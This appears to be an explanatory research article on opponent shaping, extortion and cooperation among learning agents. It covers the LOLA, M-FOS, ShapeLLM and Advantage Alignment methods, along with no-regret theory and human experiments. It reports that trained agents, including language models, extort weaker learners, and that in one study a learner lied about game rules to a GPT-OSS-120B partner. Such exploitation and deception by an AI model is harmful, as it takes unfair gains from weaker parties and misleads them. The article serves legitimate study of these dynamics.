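The team used two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm, makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which the team introduced, trains a model to predict observations, rewards and moves, including the agent's own. Before each move, the agent uses this model to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts its choice towards the move with the better predicted return. Neither method calculates how a partner's parameters will change.

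With both methods, agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues argue that adaptation within a game took the place of the naive learner's updates. These agents can be extorted because they change their play during a game, even though their parameters are fixed. Their parameters also change slowly over many games, which lets them learn to extort others.

The team tested this explanation in three steps:

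1. They trained a PPI agent against random memory-one policies only. In tests against particular fixed strategies, it worked out how its partner behaved and moved to a best response within the game.
2. They froze that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two of the new extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, as the mutual-extortion account predicts.

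The contingency rule helps explain the second step. An agent that has learned to respond well to many memory-one policies will cooperate with a partner whose contingency is only slightly above one half.

The gains from extortion depended on the training method. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round on the paper's scale, or -1.1 after conversion. Like LOLA against a naive learner, it earned more than its partner but no more than it would have from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, or -0.75 after conversion. The payoff formulas imply that its partner earned no more than -1.5.

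Each extortioner faced a frozen agent trained by its own method, so these two scores don't show that A2C is better at extortion. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen PPI agent may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C may have found a better policy for exploiting its opponent. The A2C agent's rewards also varied irregularly within each game, which they interpret as a sign of a complex adversarial strategy. The PPI agent's policy looked more like regular extortion.

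A2C was also less stable in the third step. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later collapsed into mutual defection. A2C agents did reach cooperation in the mixed pool. Continued play against varied partners may have helped, but the mixed-pool runs also used twice the learning rate and a bonus for random play ten times larger.

The experiments show extortion and cooperation at different stages of training. Weis and colleagues don't report whether the agents that ended up cooperating would still extort the frozen agent from the first step. Meulemans and colleagues' COALA-PG agents are more direct evidence, because the same trained agents cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners.

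### What happens without varied or unidentified partners

Weis and colleagues removed two parts of the mixed-pool design, one at a time. Each removal led to mutual defection with both A2C and PPI.

In one test, Weis and colleagues removed the random memory-one policies, so each agent trained only against another learning agent. They argue that agents then have no reason to learn a general way of adapting to unfamiliar partners. For PPI, the test also changed the prediction model's initial training data from 200,000 games between random memory-one policies to purely random moves. The PPI result therefore reflects the loss of varied partners both before and during reinforcement learning.

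In the other test, the memory-one policies stayed in the pool, but each agent was told at the start of a game whom it faced. It received either the exact probabilities of its partner's memory-one policy or a signal that its partner was another learning agent. The agents still met a wide range of partners but no longer needed to infer how a partner would behave.

The agents probably defected because the label let them learn separate policies for the two groups. An agent could respond well to every memory-one policy without bringing any of that behaviour into games with other learners, so those games would resemble ordinary training between two naive learners. In this experiment, agents cooperated with other learners only when they did not know that they were playing them.

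The random policies used by Weis and colleagues never learn, unlike the naive learners in the mixed pools of Meulemans and colleagues. The random policies make it useful for the learning agents to adapt, and those agents then become the adaptive partners that others can extort.

### Learning the update rule itself

Another way to avoid a hand-built shaping gradient is to learn the whole update rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with DUOS, a method introduced in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. After each game, a neural network takes as input how often each situation occurred, how the partner responded and what the agent earned. It outputs a change to the agent's log-odds of choosing each action in every situation.

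Training adjusts this network to raise the agent's return over up to 100 updates, starting each time from a random policy. It makes small random changes to the network's outputs and reinforces those followed by higher returns, so it doesn't need to differentiate through either player's learning. After training, the rule needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs.

In the initial training mixture, 40 per cent of partners are copies of the agent, 40 per cent are naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Lee and colleagues report behaviour consistent with opponent shaping. Their rule also ranked first in a tournament covering the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, by average score and by score against itself.

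DUOS provides weaker evidence that self-interest alone leads peers to cooperate. When two copies play each other in training, each receives credit for the average of their returns. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each extra cooperative move raises that average by 0.5. The training objective therefore rewards cooperation with a copy even if the copy never reciprocates. Against naive learners, the agent receives credit only for its own return.

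### Language models that shape a learner

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi, extends M-FOS and Shaper to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, prompts the shaper with the last round's moves and a running count of all earlier outcomes. The count carries over from one game to the next, so the shaper can track how its partner's behaviour changes.

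Both players used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model trained to follow instructions, and chose each move by producing a single token. The naive learner updated its parameters with PPO after every 20-round game. The shaper updated its parameters only after five games, to maximise its total payoff across all five.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. These payoffs can't be converted to the scale used elsewhere, because cooperating gives the partner three times what the cooperator gives up, rather than twice. The next table shows average payoffs per round after training, in each game's own units.

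| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | -0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper meets all three meanings of "exploits". The payoffs imply that it cooperated in about 3 per cent of rounds, while its partner cooperated in more than 99 per cent. The shaper earned more than it could have by extorting a well-adapted partner. Such a partner would earn at least 1, which it could get by always defecting, and this would limit the shaper to about 3.67.

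The learner kept cooperating although defection would have earned it a higher reward. Lack of exploration may explain this. The learner made 100 moves between updates, and at its final rate of cooperation it would have defected less than once, on average, in those 100 moves. It would therefore have had almost no experience of defection to learn from.

The result didn't depend on a cooperative starting point. The shaper also earned at least 3.95 against learners that began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. It cooperated for longer with those that started out less cooperative, then exploited them. Extra information alone didn't produce the result. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current game, both still ended up defecting.

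In Chicken, two naive learners always settled into one of the unequal equilibria, and the average of 2 comes from combining runs with different winners. The shaper consistently reached the equilibrium that favored it. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing at random, but the naive learner lost almost every round to the shaper.

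Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where each gets 4 if both hunt a stag, while hunting hares is safer but yields less. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, but with a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stags. The shaper had no reason to seek an unequal result, since 4 was the highest payoff it could get.

The last row of the table also shows mutual cooperation, but there the researchers had raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator stayed at 4, so the shaper did best when both cooperated. The result shows that a shaper can teach a selfish learner to cooperate when mutual cooperation is the shaper's best outcome, but not that a shaper with ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs would do so.

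### Language models trained to reciprocate

The main ShapeLLM experiments pair shapers only with naive learners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for cooperation between peers, using a different method, Advantage Alignment. Advantage Alignment does have a hand-built shaping term, but it avoids LOLA's second derivatives, which require too much computation for large models.

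An advantage measures how much better things turned out for a player than expected. Let A1 and A2 be the two players' advantages in the current round, and S1 the discounted sum of player 1's advantages in earlier rounds. Player 1's update weights its current move by

A1 + βγ · S1 · A2,

where β sets the strength of the shaping term and γ is the discount factor. If player 1 has recently done well, S1 is positive and the shaping term reinforces moves that help player 2. If player 1 has recently done badly, the term reinforces moves that hurt player 2. It therefore favours reciprocity, as LOLA's shaping term does in the small model. If β is zero, only the naive learner's update remains.

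Piche and colleagues first trained several families of language models without the shaping term. These models often started out fairly cooperative, but training against copies of themselves made them greedy in all three games tested.

One game is the prisoner's dilemma, with neutral labels for the two moves. In the second, Split No-Comm, players repeatedly divide items that they may value differently. Their combined payoff is highest when each item goes to the player who values it more, but each player gains by claiming everything. In Trust-and-Split, players divide coins after each privately gets a rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 instead of 1. The players exchange messages before claiming coins, so either can lie about its hand.

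The researchers then trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment. Each agent played against both its current self and stored earlier versions of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. They also cooperated with a program that always cooperated, although defecting would have given them a higher score. The next table gives their average scores in the other two games over eight random seeds.

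| Partner | Split No-Comm: agent | Split No-Comm: partner | Trust-and-Split: agent | Trust-and-Split: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 109.8 | 109.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Cooperator | 134 | 102.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Defector | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Two defectors earned 82.5 each in Split No-Comm and 27.5 each in Trust-and-Split. Advantage Alignment agents therefore did considerably better with each other than two defectors did, and lost only slightly to defectors. Piche and colleagues also conclude that the agents partly exploited cooperators. Those cooperators still earned more than defectors did with each other.

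Failed training runs may account for much of this exploitation. In two of the eight runs, the agents became greedy, and the averages include those runs. If those two agents earned what ordinary defectors earn against cooperators, the other six averaged about 131 to their partners' 114 in Split No-Comm, and both sides averaged about 43 in Trust-and-Split. This calculation is approximate, because the failed agents may not have played exactly like defectors.

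Piche and colleagues also trained naive learners against frozen partners in Trust-and-Split. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the learner came to earn much more than its partner, sometimes by misstating which hand won. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner gained no such advantage and learned to cooperate. The frozen agent had trained only against versions of itself, so it had never practiced finding out how small a share a naive learner would accept.

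The method has worked with only one family of models so far. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B Instruct in Trust-and-Split, training broke down in all three runs. The method also needs the partner's advantages during training, although the finished agent doesn't need them to play.

### Weight updates and adaptation within a conversation

Training changes a language model's behaviour by changing its weights, and the effects persist into later conversations. A model can also respond to the text of the current conversation while its weights stay fixed. The learner in the ShapeLLM experiments changed its weights, while the frozen agent in the experiments by Weis and colleagues adapted only within a game.

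Deployed language models routinely adapt within a conversation, but their weights normally stay fixed until a developer trains them further, possibly on records of earlier interactions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* suggests that models that learn continually from such data may be vulnerable to shaping. Most deployed systems are closer to the frozen agent that Weis and colleagues trained other agents to extort.

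Language models can adapt quickly enough for such shaping to be possible. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that the models detected and responded to a change in their partner's strategy within a few rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Singh didn't test whether another agent could use this adaptability to extort them. The exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B doesn't show whether this is possible either, because false claims about the rules could have worked without changing how the model responded to its partner.

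Larger language models don't reliably do better against an opponent that models their learning. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models against such an opponent in a seeker-hider game. The 3-billion-parameter model scored -4.9 as seeker and -11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored -13.0 and -16.1. The runs also differed in prompts and computing budgets, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

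Methods that differentiate through a partner's learning can also target how the partner adapts within a game. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the partner's parameter updates with a model of how the partner's beliefs change as it observes the agent's moves. This improved behaviour in some controlled games where the players' interests partly conflicted, but was less reliable in more complex games with hidden roles.

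Weis and colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning could also lead large language models to cooperate, because these models already adapt within a conversation and have learned from varied data. These two conditions aren't enough, because the language models that Piche and colleagues trained met both and still became greedy after ordinary training against copies of themselves. Adding stored earlier versions as partners didn't prevent this without the shaping term. Those partners were much less varied than the random policies Weis and colleagues used, so reinforcement learning with a broader mix of partners might still produce cooperation.

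## What makes a co-player exploitable, and how can it resist?

An agent can exploit one partner and be exploited by another. LOLA earns more than a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but M-FOS can push LOLA below the mutual-defection payoff of -2. How exploitable a learner is therefore depends on its partner's learning rule as well as its own. It also depends on whether the learner will accept a lower payoff now to get better terms later.

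### LOLA as the weaker player

Foerster and colleagues tested whether a second-order LOLA agent could exploit LOLA. This agent assumes that its partner is a LOLA agent instead of a naive learner, and differentiates through the partner's LOLA update. It earned -1.17 against LOLA, while LOLA earned -1.14. An ordinary LOLA agent earned more against LOLA, -1.04, so a player facing LOLA had no reason to switch to the second-order method. Second-order LOLA had no advantage over a naive learner either, as both earned -1.46.

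Foerster and colleagues took these scores as a sign that two LOLA agents are in a stable equilibrium, at least among learning rules that follow local gradients. They didn't claim to have proved this, and they expected that an adversary using global search might still exploit LOLA. Lu and colleagues later exploited it with M-FOS.

| LOLA's partner | LOLA's payoff | Partner's payoff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
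| Naive learner | -1.28 | -1.54 | Foerster and colleagues |
| LOLA | -1.04 | -1.04 | Foerster and colleagues |
| Second-order LOLA | -1.14 | -1.17 | Foerster and colleagues |
| M-FOS (trained by PPO) | -1.02 | -1.03 | Lu and colleagues |
| M-FOS (trained by genetic algorithm) | -2.09 | -0.73 | Lu and colleagues |

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports only the last of these scores in its main results and gives the PPO result in the appendix. Both versions of M-FOS had the same objective. The version trained by PPO ended in almost complete cooperation, although another policy would have earned it 0.30 more per round. LOLA got an equal payoff against that version because PPO didn't find the exploiting policy.

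PPO produced a more exploitative agent against naive learners than the genetic algorithm did, so the genetic algorithm wasn't the better search method in general. A learner that does well against one trained shaper may therefore still be exploitable by another with the same goal.

In matching pennies, where the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets -1, two LOLA agents nearly always learn the safe strategy of choosing at random. But M-FOS won 0.19 per round from LOLA, almost as much as the 0.20 it won from a naive learner.

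### What a strategist can take from a learner

Game theorists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which a strategist knows that the other player follows some learning algorithm. They measure the algorithm's quality by its regret, which is the most the learner could have earned by playing the same action in every round, with the other player's moves unchanged, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

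The other important quantity is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, which may be random, when the other player then chooses its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a strategist can earn an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. They assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no action has an alternative that does at least as well whatever the strategist plays.

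This condition rules out the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where defection dominates cooperation. But the theorem does apply if each "action" is a policy for a whole repeated game, as in M-FOS. Suppose the strategist chooses between tit-for-tat and constant defection, while the learner chooses between always cooperating and always defecting. The long-run payoffs, with the strategist's first, are:

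| Strategist's policy | Learner always cooperates | Learner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | -1, -1 | -2, -2 |
| Constant defection | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

If the strategist plays tit-for-tat in just over half of the games, cooperation is the learner's best response. The strategist then gets almost -0.5 and the learner slightly more than -2. The Stackelberg value is -0.5, so the theorem guarantees the strategist nearly that payoff against any no-regret learner.

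Deng and colleagues prove that when the learner has only two actions, the strategist can't get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. No-regret learning therefore stops a strategist from pushing the learner's average payoff below -2, but leaves the learner open to almost complete extortion.

A naive learner with a fixed learning rate lacks even this protection. In the earlier cycle, where the shaper alternated between tit-for-tat and constant defection, the learner averaged -2.05 per game. It would have averaged -2 by always defecting, so its regret stays at 0.05 per game however long the cycle continues.

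With three or more actions, even some no-regret learners give the strategist more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which nearly always play the action with the best cumulative record. Several standard algorithms are of this kind, including multiplicative weights, which gives more probability to actions that have done well. In their example, ε is a very small positive number and the strategist's payoff again comes first:

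| Strategist's action | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is zero. But the strategist can average almost 1 by playing Top for the first half of the rounds and Bottom for the second:

1. While the strategist plays Top, Left has the best record, so the learner plays Left and the strategist earns 0.
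2. After the switch to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round and soon falls behind. Mid would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its record is still poor because of the first half.
3. The learner therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, which gives the strategist 2 per round.

The learner has almost no regret, because no single action played throughout would have earned it noticeably more. Yet in each round where it played Right, it would have earned 1 more by playing Mid. Swap regret measures such missed gains by comparing what the learner earned with what it would have earned under the best rule for replacing each of its actions with another. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret approaches zero, no strategist can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

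Against a learner with low swap regret, a strategist's best long-run policy is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round, according to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024). *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which a strategist can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value.

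*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the strategist's advantage can take a very long time to disappear. Games with a sequence of moves also require conditions stronger than no swap regret. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is such a game, unless one treats a whole policy as a single action.

Low swap regret limits the strategist to the Stackelberg value, but in the example above that value already gives the strategist nearly all the gains. Learners with low swap regret also still have a reason to become the strategist. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that when two no-swap-regret learners play each other, either can guarantee itself its Stackelberg value by abandoning its algorithm while the other continues.

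### Refusing an unequal bargain

A player can resist extortion by refusing to cooperate. In the small model with p at 0.75, the extortioner earns -0.75 and the learner -1.5 when the learner always cooperates. If the learner stops cooperating, both earn -2. Refusal therefore lowers the learner's payoff by 0.5 per game and the extortioner's by 1.25.

Refusal can benefit the learner only if the extortioner changes its policy in response. If the policy is fixed, the learner loses 0.5 in every game it refuses. If refusal makes the extortioner raise p to 1, the learner's payoff rises from -1.5 to -1, a gain of 0.5 per game. Refusal then leaves the learner better off overall if the better terms last for more games than the refusal did.

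Lu and colleagues point out that an agent that knows its opponent can change policy could, in principle, overcome extortion by punishing it. A naive learner never punishes extortion. At p = 0.75, its gradient is +0.5 at every level of cooperation, so each update moves it towards more cooperation.

### How people respond to extortion

People often do refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. Each player got €0.30 for mutual cooperation and €0.10 for mutual defection. A lone defector got €0.50 and a lone cooperator nothing.

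Two programs were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They always cooperated after mutual cooperation, sometimes cooperated after a student defected, and let the students earn at least as much as the programs did. Both types gave the students similar financial incentives to cooperate.

| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Program's payoff per round, strong version | €0.192 | €0.237 |
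| Program's payoff per round, mild version | €0.208 | €0.235 |
| Human cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Human cooperation, first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Human cooperation, last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against but less than the generous programs did. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. Against the stronger extortioner, a 10 per cent reduction in cooperation cost the student about 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents.

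Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment motivated partly by fairness, and more than half of the students said equality had affected their decisions. Reciprocity could also explain much of the result. The students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22.0 per cent of the time after it had defected. Extortionate programs defect more often, so a reciprocator would cooperate less with them even without noticing the unequal terms.

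The programs never changed their strategies, so the students couldn't get better terms by refusing. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion did succeed in long games, but the subjects knew their opponent was a computer. They had less reason to expect that punishing it would change its behaviour, or to care whether it earned more.

Refusal can also fail against human extortioners. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, offered some players a €10 bonus for being competitive. Their partners often answered extortion with defection, and excluding the bonus, the extortioners earned less than generous players did in games with no bonus. But the extortioners didn't return cooperation more often in the last 19 of the 49 rounds, and the bonus more than made up for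 their losses from refusal.

A partner who is easy to replace has even less power to refuse. In one treatment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player in each group could replace another. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't extort. Their partners' average fell from 22.1 to 16.1.

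Whether extortion succeeds also depends on the rules of the game. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where extortionate strategies formed part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down when people attempted extortion.

### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

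A player can resist extortion without giving up cooperation altogether. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a fixed strategy unbending if an extortioner playing against it earns less by demanding a larger share. The extortioner then maximises its payoff by lowering its extortion factor to 1, which gives both players the same payoff.

Generous tit-for-tat is an example in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Suppose a player always returns cooperation and forgives one defection in five. The next table uses the payoff formulas to compare this player with one that always cooperates.

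| Extortion factor | Extortioner against constant cooperator | Constant cooperator | Extortioner against unbending player | Unbending player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.00 | -1.00 | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| 1.5 | -0.88 | -1.25 | -1.25 | -1.50 |
| 2.5 | -0.75 | -1.50 | -1.38 | -1.75 |
| 5 | -0.64 | -1.73 | -1.44 | -1.89 |

The unbending player has a contingency of 0.8, so its partner gains by cooperating more. Any partner's long-run payoff against it is −1.6 + 0.6·s, where s is the partner's cooperation rate, so no partner can earn more than −1, however much foresight it has. But at an extortion factor of 2.5, the unbending player earns 0.25 less than it would by always cooperating, and a constant defector can push its payoff down to −2.2.

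Chen and Fu found four classes of unbending strategy. One member is PSO Gambler, which earlier researchers had designed with particle swarm optimisation, a computer search method. With the common payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, an extortioner with a factor of 2 earns 2.0 against PSO Gambler, which earns 1.5. The extortioner outscores its opponent, but both earn less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

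The same trade-off appears in evolving populations. Chen and Fu calculate that selection can favour PSO Gambler over this extortioner only in populations of at least three. In a population of two, only the players' scores against each other count. In larger populations, PSO Gamblers also earn 3 from each other, while extortioners earn only 1 from each other.

These results hold only if the unbending player keeps its strategy fixed. If the generous tit-for-tat player above were a naive learner facing a fixed extortioner with p at 0.75, following its gradient would make it forgive more and more defections until it always cooperated, with a contingency of zero.

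The M-MAML baseline had a similar weakness, because it usually started close to tit-for-tat but then followed its naive gradient. M-FOS earned -0.67 against it, while M-MAML earned -1.86. Against a player that kept playing tit-for-tat, M-FOS could not have earned more than -1 in the long run.

Chen and Fu also let both players learn and varied their relative speeds. When only the extortioner learns, it moves towards fair terms, and when only the other player learns, that player gives in to extortion. In simulations between these extremes, fast-learning players could still enforce fairness if they stayed partly unbending. This work is theoretical, and Chen and Fu acknowledge that real players may find extortion hard to detect or give up resisting too soon.

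### What a learner needs in order to refuse

A learner can refuse to be exploited because its designer has fixed its strategy in advance, or because its objective includes fairness as well as its own payoff. A learner that maximizes only its own payoff needs some way to account for the future benefit of refusing.

LOLA's shaping term can provide this in the small model. When the learner cooperates more, the extortioner's own-payoff term pushes p down faster. If a learner that always cooperates accounts for this effect with a look-ahead rate of 0.4, the shaping term adds −0.8 to its update. Its ordinary gradient at p = 0.75 is +0.5, so the total is −0.3 and the learner starts to cooperate less.

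But the shaping term works only as well as it predicts the partner. LOLA had this term and still scored -2.09 against M-FOS, because the term predicted the next step of a naive learner, while M-FOS was following a policy trained against LOLA.

A learner without access to its partner's parameters has to learn from experience whether refusal works. It needs memory that lasts across its own updates to compare the partner's terms before and after it refused. It also needs an objective that covers enough later games to make up for the initial loss from refusing. A naive learner has neither, because each update depends only on its return against the partner's current policy.

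To resist exploitation, a co-player must also train with partners that give way when it refuses a bad bargain. Weis and colleagues trained agents against random memory-one policies. These agents could remember a whole game and had an incentive to sacrifice early rounds for later ones. But their partners never changed their policies, so refusing a bad bargain could never have won the agents a better one, and the trained agents could be extorted.

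## Does cooperation with peers show good intent towards weaker agents?

An agent's cooperation with its peers is weak evidence that it will treat weaker partners fairly. Cooperating with a peer that reciprocates raises an agent's own return, so an agent has reason to do it whether it values only that return or the peer's as well. These two kinds of agent differ mainly in how they treat partners that can't punish an unequal bargain.

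"Intent" here means whether an agent's objective includes only its own return or its partner's return as well. The definition doesn't require the agent to have feelings or awareness.

### Intent as a weight on the partner's return

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent's concern for others with a single number, λ. With two players, agent 1 maximises

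V1 + λ·V2.

At λ = 0 the agent is purely self-interested, and at λ = 1 it values both returns equally. If λ is negative, it gains from its partner's losses. Maximising the average of the two returns is the same as setting λ to 1, because halving the total doesn't change which policy is best.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the payoff formulas turn this objective into

−2(1 + λ) + (2 − λ)·s2 + (2λ − 1)·s1,

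where s1 and s2 are again the two cooperation rates. If λ is above one half, the agent gains from each of its own cooperative moves, even if its partner never responds. If λ is below one half, each such move is a cost, and the agent needs a response that makes up for it.

An agent and a tit-for-tat player cooperate at the same rate in the long run. If that rate is s, the agent's objective is (1 + λ)(s − 2), which increases with s whenever λ is above −1. Even an agent with λ = −0.5, which counts a loss of 1 for its partner as a gain of 0.5 for itself, therefore does best by cooperating with a tit-for-tat player.

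When a naive learner already cooperates all the time, the only part of the shaper's objective that depends on the shaper's own cooperation rate p is (2λ − 1)·p, where λ is the weight it gives to its partner's return. A patient shaper raises p to 1 if λ is above one half. If λ is below one half, it lowers p as far as it can without losing the learner's cooperation. A shaper with λ = 0.3 therefore extorts the learner even though it gives some weight to the learner's return.

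### How far one observation should move a belief

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer thinks a shaper is equally likely to be selfish (λ = 0) or caring (λ = 1). Of the selfish shapers, 90 per cent cooperate with peers, and of the caring ones, 99 per cent do. The observer sees the shaper cooperate with a peer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is caring is now

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 0.52.

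The observation was almost as likely under either objective, so it hardly changes the odds.

Suppose the observer now watches the shaper with a naive learner. Suppose also that 95 per cent of caring shapers and 10 per cent of selfish ones divide the gains about equally with such a partner. Some selfish shapers do this because they have reason to reciprocate fully, as LOLA does in the small model when its look-ahead rate is 0.5 or more.

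| What the observer sees | Selfish shapers that do this | Caring shapers that do this | Probability of caring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a peer | 90% | 99% | 52% |
| Fails to cooperate with a peer | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Divides the gains equally with a naive learner | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| Takes most of the gains from a naive learner | 90% | 5% | 5% |

After one trial with the weaker partner, the probability of good intent rises to 90 per cent if the agent divides the gains equally and falls to 5 per cent if it doesn't. The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If 40 per cent of selfish shapers divided the gains equally, an equal division would still raise the probability to 70 per cent.

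About 24 independent observations of peer cooperation would be as informative as one equal division with a naive learner. But repeated games with the same shaper aren't independent, because a selfish shaper that has learned to cooperate with peers will keep doing so. A failure to cooperate with a peer is more informative than cooperation, because in this example it is ten times as common among selfish shapers as among the others.

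### M-FOS with two objectives

In experiments, M-FOS extorted weaker partners when it maximised its own return, but led them to full cooperation when it maximised the average return of all players. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, mutual cooperation was the only outcome that still occurred after training with the second objective, whichever of the tested partners M-FOS trained against.

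Both players then earn -1 per round, much more than naive partners earned against the own-return version. Games between peers could hardly have revealed this difference, because two own-return M-FOS agents already earned -1.01 each. Agents that gave more weight to each other's returns could have earned only 0.01 more each.

A caring shaper can't cooperate all the time, because a naive learner would then learn to defect. To reach full cooperation, the average-return shaper also has to withhold cooperation after the learner defects. Its best fixed policy against the learner is tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the learner cooperates (p = 1) and never after it defects (q = 0). Punishing defection is therefore not evidence of a selfish objective, whereas a shaper that defects after the learner has cooperated is more likely to have one.

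An agent can also value the average return without valuing fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is highest when both players cooperate, which also gives them equal payoffs. In the version of Chicken used by Lu and colleagues, the two payoffs sum to zero unless the players crash, so an agent that values only the average return would be indifferent between both players swerving and a weaker partner always swerving while the agent goes straight.

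The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that fair cooperation between a strong shaper and weaker learners has to come from the objective that people choose for the shaper. The evidence comes from learning algorithms in a small game, and the article leaves a theoretical proof to later work. In that game, shapers with the original objective cooperated with each other but still extorted weaker learners, and changing the objective was enough to end the extortion.

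### When agents don't know whom they face

In the identity experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents cooperated with other learning agents when they had to infer whom they faced, and defected when they were given a label identifying their partner. This suggests that cooperation can depend on uncertainty about the partner. All of these agents maximised their own return, so their cooperation with peers changed while their intent, in the sense used here, stayed the same.

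This experiment doesn't show how a cooperative agent would treat a weaker partner once it recognised one. The agents that received labels defected against their peers, and the experiment didn't measure how they divided gains with naive learners. The labels were also present throughout training, so they changed what the agents learned. Telling an already cooperative agent whom it faces might have a smaller effect, or none.

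Opponent-shaping agents can cooperate with peers without being uncertain about their partners. LOLA agents cooperate even though each can read the other's parameters. COALA-PG agents weren't told which partners were naive learners, but still extorted them because they could recognise them from how they played. Hiding a partner's identity therefore protects it only if its behaviour doesn't reveal how weak it is.

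### What peer cooperation does establish

An agent that cooperates with its peers doesn't defect unconditionally, and it may be easier to live with than one that does. But an extortioner doesn't defect unconditionally either, and like a reciprocator, it bases its moves on its partner's. An agent that reciprocates with its peers therefore has most of what it needs to extort a naive learner.

A second argument is about whole populations. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Milinski (2022) estimated that extortion could spread to at most about 40 per cent of a human population, because extortioners defect against each other. Because M-FOS agents cooperate with each other, the Foundation puts the corresponding figure for M-FOS at zero and infers that a world of only M-FOS agents would be as prosocial as possible.

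The inference is reasonable for that world, but the same fact also helps extortion spread before that world is reached. Human extortioners do worse as they become more common, which limits their spread. M-FOS agents extort naive learners but cooperate with each other, so their spread isn't limited in this way. With the scores that Lu and colleagues report, M-FOS agents would average between -0.51 and -1.01 in any mixture of the two types, and naive learners between -1.98 and -2.14. Every naive learner would have a reason to switch to M-FOS, and those who couldn't would do slightly worse as more of the others switched.

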